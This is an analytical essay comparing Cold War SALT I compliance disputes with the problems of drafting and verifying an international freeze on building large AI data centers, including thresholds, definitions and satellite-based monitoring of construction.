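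Restricting the intelligence left the public with little information to weigh against specific accusations. Muskie observed that people are more inclined to believe a specific charge than a general assurance when nobody answers the charge specifically. The Pentagon had reached much the same conclusion in 1976. It denied that the restrictions had delayed any complaint to Moscow, but conceded that they may have appeared to do so and encouraged rumors. It wrote that the policy may have been "somewhat self-defeating" in that respect.

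### Did the Soviet Union comply?

The State Department's 1979 report found no Soviet violation of the Interim Agreement. Graybeal agreed, though he did find one violation of the procedures made under it, the late dismantling of old launchers in 1976. The report appeared a month after SALT II was signed, when the administration had strong reason to reassure the Senate. Graybeal had left the government, but he was defending a process he had helped run.

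Buchheim told Senator Charles Percy in a written answer that in all the cases the United States had raised over the previous four years, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the American concern. This slightly overstated the record. It fairly describes the silos and the SA-5 radar, but not the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept.

Some of Melvin Laird's charges of flagrant violation concerned the ABM Treaty. For example, Percy said that Laird had accused the Soviet Union of testing a mobile missile-defense radar. The State Department replied that crews could erect the radar in months but could not readily move or hide it. The dispute was about what the equipment could do, which better intelligence could in principle settle.

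Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, compiled the longest list of charges under the Interim Agreement. His *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984) lists ten "violations and circumventions", a heading that does not distinguish between the two. The following table separates the disputes about fact from those about what the agreement required.

| McClure's charge | What the disagreement is about |
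|---|---|
| Replacing the light SS-11 with the SS-19 | Obligation: whether the American definition of "heavy" applied |
| Late dismantling and false reports of it | Moscow admitted the delay; the accuracy of its reports is a question of fact |
| Returning missile equipment to deactivated sites | Fact |
| Keeping 18 SS-9s operational at a test range | Mostly fact: whether they were only for testing and training |
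| Building III-X silos too similar to launchers | Obligation: Article I bans additional launchers, not similar-looking silos |
| More camouflage, concealment and encoding of test data | Both: how much there was, and whether it impeded verification |
| Building more than 68 missile submarines when the limit was 62 | Mostly obligation: when a new submarine begins to count |
| Breaking a pledge by Brezhnev not to build mobile ICBMs | Mostly obligation: the agreement did not cover mobile launchers |
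| Placing SS-11s at sites for shorter-range missiles, for secret launch without silos | Fact |
| Keeping at least 1,300 old ICBMs in storage | Mostly obligation: the agreement limited launchers, not missiles |

The charge about SS-11s at other missile sites would, if true, be the most serious for the freeze, because the Soviet Union would have gained ICBM launch positions outside the permitted total. McClure's list gives no evidence for it. His charge about the III-X silos is weaker than the original American concern, because by 1984 he no longer claimed that they held missiles, only that they resembled silos that did.

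The submarine charge depends heavily on which boats are counted. The Heritage Foundation had already reported 64 Soviet boats in 1978, two above the limit. The Carter administration answered that the additional boats had not begun sea trials, so the Soviet Union had not broken the limit on deployment. Laird had told Congress in 1972 that he would consider exceeding 62 boats a violation of the agreement's intent, but that was only an American interpretation.

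McClure also had President Ronald Reagan's report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance printed in the *Congressional Record*. In it, the administration accused the Soviet Union of violations or probable violations of several agreements, including those on biological weapons and missile defense. None of the report's seven issues concerned the Interim Agreement. This omission does not clear the Soviet Union, because the administration was still studying other issues and the 1972 agreement had expired long before. Still, the administration was willing to accuse Moscow of other violations and did not include McClure's charge about the silos.

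Reagan's report also distinguished breaches of legal obligations from breaches of political commitments, and violations from probable violations. McClure's list on the Interim Agreement makes neither distinction.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether American unilateral statements and the "spirit" of the agreement bound the Soviet Union. They did not, as in the SS-19 dispute, and a unilateral statement could even help the other side. In April 1972 the American delegation said it would not object to certain uses of radars on test ranges, such as tracking for safety or instrumentation. When the United States later questioned the SA-5 radar, the Soviets answered that it was being used for instrumentation. Graybeal thought the 1972 statement might have hurt the American case.

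The Heritage Foundation's argument about the spirit of the agreement was better than a simple charge of cheating. It conceded that the SS-19 had not violated the letter of SALT I and that the Soviet Union generally did not consider itself bound by an agreement's spirit. But it thought legal arguments could distract from what Soviet behavior showed about Moscow's attitude to arms control. Graybeal would not have disputed much of this. He did not believe the Soviets would sign an agreement they planned to violate, but he expected them to push it to its limits.

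A 1976 Pentagon paper found that the SS-19 deployment did not violate Article II, but suggested that "circumvention" might be a more exact word for it, because the same reading of the article would allow missiles only slightly smaller than the SS-9. The paper recommended that the next agreement include a definition of a heavy missile that both governments accepted.

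## What a freeze on large AI data centers would have to define

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed drafts of an international agreement on AI. The draft would control what developers do with AI chips, but it would not stop anyone from building a data center. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and want to prevent anyone from creating an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the agreement.

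The draft's main limit applies to training, the computation that produces or improves a model. The limit is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

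To enforce the limit, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities they had declared. Large existing data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to bigger sites. New chips could go only to declared sites, and the United States and China could jointly cap annual chip production. Construction would remain legal, and Scher and colleagues expect that some declared sites might need more capacity to house chips moved from elsewhere.

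The draft provides for inspectors, which the 1972 Interim Agreement did not, but it also borrows wording on national technical means from the ABM Treaty. This wording closely matches Article V of the Interim Agreement but leaves out the exception for current construction practices, which caused trouble over the Minuteman shelters. An owner therefore could not defend a new cover over a building site by claiming that its crews had always used one.

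Other international proposals also focus on chips and training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, describes them as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on technical mechanisms that do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on. One of them, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine caps on FLOP with chip registries and licenses. A ban on construction would need less new technology, which is much of its appeal.

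### What governments have agreed or proposed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about data centers. None of the reports cited here mentions a limit on them. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of accidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules. In November, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

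Proposals to stop construction are mostly domestic. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. By March, towns and counties had already passed about 54 moratorium measures, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium on New AI Data Centers*. The August 2026 halt to grid approvals in Texas was also domestic. Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026) call for a pause across Europe in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*, because of the cost of energy and what they see as weak evidence of need.

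A domestic pause is much easier to write than an international freeze, because the government that imposes it can issue subpoenas, send inspectors and refuse permits. The Senate bill provides for or allows all three. But the government can also lift the pause whenever it likes, so a rival gains no assurance from it. The bill contains no agreement for other countries to join, though it does press them to pass comparable laws by banning exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without them. Its definitions are still useful, because its drafters had to turn the idea of a construction freeze into legal text.

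### An Article I for data centers

A ban adapted from the sentence that froze silos in 1972 might read:

> Each Party undertakes not to start construction of additional AI data centers with more than 20 megawatts of IT power after the date of signature, and not to permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.

IT power is the electrical power drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Starting the freeze on the date of signature closes the five-week gap that the drafters left in 1972. The words "fixed" and "land-based" are left out because in 1972 they exempted launchers on vehicles and in submarines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses seabed data centers as a possible way around an AI treaty. It is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale training needs, but there is no reason to exempt them.

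"AI data center" is harder to define. Under the Senate bill, a site qualifies if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second is that it has more than 20 megawatts of power and its design allows either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. The second test is better for a freeze on construction because an unfinished building is not yet used for AI, but its plans already show how much power and cooling each rack will get. Some scientific computing centers would probably also meet this test, so the parties would need a procedure for exemptions.

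A freeze on "additional" data centers requires a list of existing ones. In 1972 each government relied on its own count of the other's silos. Each silo was a distinct object, whereas a data center has no natural boundary. The Senate bill treats connected sites as one data center if they have a common owner or operator. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, groups buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network links them. Two unconnected halls 5 kilometers apart could therefore count as one data center for Epoch AI and two under the bill. If a fiber cable makes sites "otherwise connected", the bill could also count sites in different states as one data center.

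### Buildings, campuses, megawatts or chips

A limit on the number of buildings would be simple, but it would encourage owners to build enormous ones and would count a 5-megawatt hall the same as a 200-megawatt one. Counting campuses has the same problem, since the sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. The limit therefore needs a measure of size, and the choice between power and computing capacity changes the ranking of the largest sites.

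| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

A freeze could measure data centers by power or by computing capacity, which is counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. The New Carlisle site in Indiana ranks first by power, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has 36 percent more computing capacity with 9 percent less power. Capacity is closer to what a freeze is meant to control, but it changes whenever the owner replaces the chips, and nobody can see that replacement from outside. Power is the more practical unit because it depends on equipment that an owner cannot quickly add.

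The draft article uses the bill's figure of 20 megawatts but applies it to IT power. The bill counts the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI puts at 20 to 50 percent more than the IT power alone. The bill's limit therefore equals about 13 to 17 megawatts of IT power.

A 20-megawatt site could hold 16,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents at the densities in the table. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which their ban on training applies. A site just under 20 megawatts could reach that level in less than a day at the same efficiency. A freeze with a 20-megawatt threshold would therefore not substitute for a limit on training.

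The freeze would still make the largest projects harder to repeat. Matching Colossus 2 with new sites below the limit would take roughly 45 to 70 sites working together. A lower limit would make this even harder, but it would also cover many more buildings, including small sites that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 8 to 13 megawatts at the same densities. Setting the limit far below that would achieve little without inspectors to check it.

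### When construction starts

Building a silo began with an excavation that had no other use, but the early stages of building a data center look more like ordinary construction, and its purpose can't be proved until the last stage.

| Starting point | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing land | Earliest sign | Cheap to do at many sites, and the land may be for a warehouse |
| Laying foundations | Requires a real commitment, like a silo excavation | Does not show what the building will hold |
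| Connecting to the grid | Leaves records and indicates size | A site may generate its own power |
| Installing chips | Shows that the site is for AI | Happens indoors, after the building is up |

A treaty that defined data centers by their grid connections would miss sites that don't depend on the grid. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports that the White House's AI policy framework would let data centers generate their own power. A halt to grid approvals can still slow construction where most projects depend on the grid.

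The laying of foundations is probably the best point for the ban to begin. If it began with land clearing, either side could file many complaints about empty fields. If it began with chip installation, an owner could legally finish a huge building and then ask for permission to fill it. Any foundation for a building designed to meet the power and cooling test would count as a start. If the building's purpose was unclear, the owner's government would have to explain it, as the Soviet Union had to explain the launch-control silos.

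A rule about foundations would not stop an owner from converting an existing building, such as an old factory or an ordinary data center. Article I left a similar gap for shorter-range launchers. The data center article would need a second sentence banning conversions and expansions that take a site above 20 megawatts or above the power recorded for it on the list.

### Sites under way at the cut-off

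SALT I let each side finish the launchers it had begun. This added little in 1972, because the roughly 90 Soviet silos under construction were less than 6 percent of the Soviet total. The same rule could exempt a much larger share of AI data centers, because the industry is growing.

The 96 data centers on Epoch AI's list have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts including overhead. Epoch AI's summary has no matching total for unfinished capacity, so the parties would have to establish one before they could know how much capacity an exemption would add. Thorne and colleagues, who are campaigning against the expansion of data centers in France, report that the French government has announced 63 new ones that would need 28.6 gigawatts, about one and a half times the total power of all 96. That figure may include ordinary data centers, and developers may never build some of the 63.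 But if a freeze exempted every announced project, France's plans alone could more than double the capacity on Epoch AI's list.

The Senate bill, by contrast, would not let work "commence or proceed", so construction on a half-built data center would have to stop. This removes any doubt about which sites are exempt. But it would also leave owners with unfinished buildings they had started legally, and a government that agreed to this rule would face demands for compensation.

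A narrower version of the 1972 rule would be better. Each government would list the buildings whose foundations were complete on the cut-off date, with the IT power planned for each. Owners would have a fixed period to finish those buildings, up to the listed power, and anything else on the same campus would count as additional. Otherwise, one unfinished building could keep everything planned for the campus "under active construction". The Senate bill describes a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana as the size of Manhattan, and a site that large has room for many later buildings. So although the whole campus should count when deciding whether a data center is large, permission to finish construction should apply only to specific buildings.

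### What counts as moving a data center

The data center version of Article I would bar owners from relocating data centers, just as the original barred governments from relocating silos. If an owner closed a site in Ohio and started building one in Texas, the Texas site would count as an additional data center.

But most of what makes a data center valuable can be moved by truck. An owner can take the chips out of one hall and install them in another that has spare power and cooling. This requires no construction, so a rule against new starts would not apply. The list of sites would stay the same while the computing capacity at each changed.

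Moving chips between listed sites matters less if the freeze limits power. The chips still need electricity, so neither site can exceed its recorded power and the total stays within the freeze. The owner can concentrate the best chips at one site, up to that site's power limit. If the freeze instead limited H100-equivalents, the list would need correcting after every shipment.

Chips that leave the listed sites are a bigger problem. After an upgrade, an owner could install the old chips in many small halls below the threshold, or sell them to a country outside the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, and would let inspectors watch. Owners would also have to register any serial numbers the chips have. A construction freeze could adopt the notice requirement for shipments abroad but exempt transfers between listed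 sites, which would avoid much of the paperwork. Without inspectors, however, the notices would be unverified.

A company can also relocate its work without moving any chips, by renting capacity in another country and sending the data over a network. The fifth-largest site by power on Epoch AI's list is in Malaysia, with 473 megawatts. If only the United States and China froze construction, their companies could pay someone to build in Malaysia or elsewhere and use the new sites remotely. This would comply with a ban on construction at home, just as the Soviet Union could put missiles on submarines without violating a ban on land-based launchers.

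The phrase "anyone under its jurisdiction" could cover a company's projects abroad, including long leases that pay for a new building, if the parties agreed to read it that way. It would not cover a foreign firm that built a data center at its own expense and rented it to any customer. To restrict such firms, the agreement would need more members or a ban on chip sales to non-members, both of which Scher and colleagues propose.

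### Who would be bound

In 1972 the two governments owned every launcher they limited, and each could comply by giving orders to its armed forces. Private companies own most large AI data centers in the United States, and the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's site in Abilene, and Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site, which also carries the name of the AI developer Anthropic.

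The treaty would bind governments, which would then have to bind companies by law. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The domestic law should apply to owners, operators and builders. If it applied only to owners, a developer could avoid it by having someone else hold the title.

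Private ownership also makes it harder to define a violation. Only the Soviet state could have decided to build a new Soviet silo, but a company might lay the foundation for a prohibited data center in Nevada because it misread the rules or hoped nobody would notice. The agreement should therefore give a government a short period, perhaps 30 days, to stop the work after learning of it, and treat a failure to do so as the government's own breach. This rule would probably be harder to apply to China, where outsiders may find it difficult to tell a private decision from an official one.

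### Why freeze construction at all

The best argument for a freeze is that it could keep other AI agreements workable for longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. If computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats in secret can reach the paused frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one stylized example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan's result suggests that slower growth in capacity would also extend cooperation, though these figures are not a forecast.

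A freeze on buildings would slow that growth but not end it, because owners could still install better chips. Methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same data centers could do what would take 27 times their capacity today. Their draft therefore also restricts research.

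A freeze would preserve the American lead, because the United States has more large AI data centers than any other country on Epoch AI's list. China may see its position as closer to the Soviet Union's in 1964, when Moscow was behind and rejected a freeze, than in 1972, when it agreed to one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel reported by VOA that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

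Some Americans would object for the opposite reason. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and that a race led by authoritarian states would make catastrophic accidents more likely. They would presumably see a freeze as wasting that chance. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up the American lead, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Gan is less worried, because a follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests.

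Unequal terms, as in 1972, would make a freeze more attractive to Beijing. China could finish more of its unfinished sites, or both countries could build up to a common ceiling. A common ceiling would remove the freeze's main monitoring advantage, because a new building would no longer be a violation in itself and each side would have to measure the other's total. An allowance for named sites would be easier to check. Congress would probably resist unequal terms, however, as it did with the Jackson amendment in 1972.

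A freeze limited to large sites with high power per rack would leave much of the data center industry alone. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WIBC that the proposed American moratorium would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, but its figure of 4.7 million jobs supported by US data centers in 2023 covers the whole industry. Existing AI data centers would keep running under a freeze, and they may have some room for growth, because Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Part of the unused capacity is for maintenance.

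These replies do not fully answer the objection. Owners often put AI chips and other computers in the same building, and demand for AI services would keep growing while the supply of large buildings did not. Prices would probably rise, and hospitals and small firms would compete with AI developers for the same capacity. The parties could exempt some projects, but each exemption would be another possible source of dispute.

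**A freeze would reward a rush to build.** Companies that expected one would have a strong incentive to lay foundations before it began, and those that waited would lose out. Governments would find it hard to keep negotiations secret from an industry this large. The rush could leave more capacity in place than if the talks had never happened.

The two governments could reduce this incentive by announcing at the start of talks that no foundation laid after that day would qualify for the exemption. The United States and the Soviet Union took a weaker step in May 1972, when they agreed to observe the accords before they entered into force. An early cut-off works only if companies believe the talks will succeed, since otherwise they would risk little by building anyway. A completion deadline would also help. A company can pour concrete at 20 sites in a few months, but it would then have to find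 enough power equipment and chips to finish all 20 in time, or lose the exemption for those left unfinished.

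## Whether new or relocated data centers can be seen from outside

A large data center is much easier to photograph from orbit than a missile silo. A silo pit was several meters wide, while the halls of a large data center can cover 100,000 square meters. In free satellite pictures with 10-meter pixels, a building that size covers about a thousand pixels. Epoch AI reports that low-resolution pictures are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, whereas Hexagon sent back film about once a month. Finding an unannounced data center, or working out what a building is for, is harder.

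### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines how much ordinary satellite photographs can show about two sites. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's data center project, so the two sources are not fully independent. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the author compared dated pictures with announcements by the builder, Khazna. At Colossus, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, the author identified the equipment around the building and compared it with permits and utility documents.

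Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each at Ajman.

| Date | What Khazna had announced | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing about this location | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 2024 | Ground broken, with operation due by the third quarter of 2025 | A marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete, with the initial phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April |
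| August 2025 | Original date for operation: July to September | Steel structures only nearing completion |

The clearest mismatch between Khazna's account and the satellite pictures is in April 2025. Khazna's press release, which referred to "steel structures", came 18 days after the satellite picture, but crews were still laying what looks like concrete in late May and June. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The same release moved the completion date back by more than a year, which fits the pictures much better than the original schedule.

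The first row matters more for a freeze. Work was visible five months before Khazna announced the project, but the yards stood near a housing development and could have served almost any kind of construction. The author knew what the site had become, but an analyst looking at the same picture in May 2024 would have had little reason to suspect a data center.

At Colossus, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

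Photographs from a commissioned airplane flight revealed the 35 turbines. A foreign government could not arrange such a flight, but the author thinks the same count could have been made by satellite, which is plausible because a later count was made that way. However, the count from the airplane showed a breach only because local permits gave a number to compare it with.

The study also estimated the capacity of a new substation at Colossus at about 150 megawatts, and the local utility later confirmed that xAI had requested this much additional power. But the estimate relied on a comparison with a similar substation whose planned capacity the utility had already published. An analyst would have had less information in a country where utilities publish nothing.

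### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use that equipment to estimate what is inside:

1. They look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older databases. If they know only the county, they search pictures of it for cleared land and familiar building designs.
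2. They use free low-resolution pictures to date the clearing of land and the construction of buildings and roofs.
3. They buy sharper pictures, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, to identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
4. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Multiplying by the number of units, and dividing by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, gives the IT power.
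5. They infer the type of chip from estimates of which chips the owner had acquired about three months earlier. Dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the other equipment, gives the number of chips.
6. They compare the result with permits, substations, backup generators and company statements.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

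OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, illustrates how power relates to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the first building there has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself uses about 1.2. Each chip has the computing capacity of about 2.5 H100s, so the building has the capacity of about 127,000 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where other figures were available for comparison, its cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of them. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers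 for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

An error of this size would matter mainly near the freeze's threshold of 20 megawatts. If analysts estimated a site's power at 28 megawatts, a factor of 1.4 in either direction would give a range of 20 to 39 megawatts. Assuming errors are equally likely in both directions, the site would have about a one in ten chance of being under the limit. The Abilene site has about 40 times the threshold power, so this uncertainty would not affect a finding of violation there.

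Computing capacity is less certain than power because nobody outside can see the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data center with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from them the number and type of chips. They are largely right about chips, but this matters less for a freeze that limits power.

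### Abilene from cleared land to operation

Abilene is one of the best-documented large sites. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The September and December 2024 dates come from Cleanview, which tracks data centers and the power plants that developers build for them, in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* and a separate timeline.

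| Date | Stage | Time until Building 1 was operating |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 16 months |
| September 2024 | The first two buildings start to rise above the ground | 12 months |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete | 9 months |
| 28 June 2025 | Chillers in place and Building 1 nearly finished | 3 months |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 complete, with cars parked neatly beside it | None |

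In the September 2025 picture, trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Chillers were partly in place at Building 3, and Building 4 had only its roof. One photograph of a campus can show several stages of construction at once, which helps analysts forecast when the later buildings will open.

The developer, Crusoe, did not apply for an air permit for the on-site power plant until January 2025, about seven months after land clearing began. A monitor who relied on that filing would have lost almost half the warning time.

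The end of construction is harder to date than the beginning. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but there were fewer cars outside than at the first two. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that only 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which matched the capacity of Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May. For Buildings 5 and 6 it relied on an Oracle earnings call in September, and for the last two it extrapolated from earlier buildings. By its estimate, the whole campus reached 824 megawatts in November 2026, 29 months after land clearing began.

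An older forecast shows how uncertain such dates are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach one gigawatt of total power, including overhead, in July 2026. At about 147 megawatts per building, one gigawatt takes seven buildings, and Oracle had delivered only six by 10 September. The forecast was at least two months too early. A monitor can tolerate this error, because a late opening gives more warning.

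### How much warning construction gives

The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 were expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. This range is partly a forecast, because the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2 and several of the other sites had not reached a gigawatt either. A first building can open long before a campus reaches a gigawatt.

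| Site | First visible work | First capacity in use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| Galaxy, Inner Mongolia | After July 2025 | October 2026 | about 15 months at most |

The Galaxy campus belongs to the Chinese company Envision. Satellite pictures examined by Al Jazeera's open-source unit showed farmland and a small village there in July 2025 and huge buildings about 15 months later, according to Lebanon24's Arabic news report *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September and found that Envision had built the first 120 megawatts in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

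The earliest stage of construction gives the longest warning but the least certain evidence. The proposed ban would apply at the foundation stage, which comes about a year before operation at a site like Abilene. The layout of the foundations may show how the owner plans to arrange the racks. Epoch AI assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after its roof is on, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Once chillers are visible, perhaps three months remain, although the order of these stages can vary. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese campus where builders installed every chiller on one building before they finished its roof.

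A year is enough time to ask another government about a building and wait for an answer, but it may not be enough to settle a dispute about the building's purpose. The dispute over the launch-control silos took nearly four years to settle. The largest projects leave more time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the first clearing at a planned 1,400-megawatt site in Texas to August 2025, and no computing equipment was operating there the following July. At another site, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, earthworks and building pads were visible in June 2026, with completion planned for 2028.

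Images show construction progress more reliably than company schedules do. The Financial Times used data from SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis, to identify projects likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies denied being late. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027* counts nearly 600 projects announced for 2026 and forecasts that only about 200 will open that year. SynMax has a commercial interest in showing that announcements are unreliable, but the evidence from Ajman supports the same conclusion. Governments listing unfinished sites for a freeze should therefore check the ground at each one.

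### What thermal pictures add

An ordinary photograph can show that cooling equipment is in place, but not whether it is running. A thermal camera records heat, so it can help tell a working data center from a finished but idle one.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey that found cooling units installed across the roof of one building, all of them cold. The company concluded that the building had no power yet. That reasoning is sound for a building that is supposed to be at full load, but a few racks under test might not produce much visible heat. The example is also a single case from a firm that sells such surveys.

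Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a data center has started operating. Because Epoch AI does not sell thermal cameras, this is some independent support for the method. But a drone has to fly near the site, so it is of little use to a government that must observe from outside the country.

Satellites would avoid that problem, but there is less evidence that they would work. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research. It expects HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, could pick up useful heat signatures from buildings and equipment. The satellite's pictures have a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, so one of the large fans at Omaha would be one or two pixels wide. That may be enough to tell whether a row of cooling towers is hot, but probably not to count the fans.

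Ordinary pictures sometimes contain the same information. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan can leave colored traces. Epoch AI used such traces to conclude that the first building at Horinger was operating in June 2025, and later saw condensed water vapor above its cooling towers. Another building on the campus had no vapor above it and a crane still overhead, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running at full capacity.

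A data center doesn't give off much heat until it is running, which is too late for heat to be the first warning that someone has broken a ban on new construction. Heat would be more useful for checking whether an owner had started up a building that was supposed to stay unfinished or empty.

### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It argues that this combination distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. A warehouse may have an equally large flat roof, but it has loading bays and trucks along its sides instead.

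The Federation of American Scientists is less confident, warning that it may not be feasible to find even very large data centers "from scratch without previously knowing their locations", because their buildings can look too generic. Designs also differ between companies and countries. In China and the Gulf, for example, substations are often indoors.

These positions are closer than they seem, because Epoch AI usually starts with a hint. It found Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading about them in the *New York Times*, and recognized the buildings from one it had already identified in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while searching for a Meta data center in Ohio. Neither case shows that analysts could search a whole country and find every data center. The Federation of American Scientists says software that searches automatically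 is still mostly an idea.

A government could search far more thoroughly than a small research group. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the price range in the Federation's study, taking sharp pictures of all of China once would cost about $144 million. That is too much for most researchers but not for the United States, which also has its own satellites. Analysts could also narrow the search to areas near large power lines, where Epoch AI finds many new American sites clustered.

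**AI data centers are harder to distinguish from other data centers.** Dense cooling is a useful clue because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. At Horinger, Epoch AI counts two zones of the campus as suitable for AI and excludes a third because its cooling is less dense. But the fans outside a scientific computing center can look the same as those outside an AI data center.

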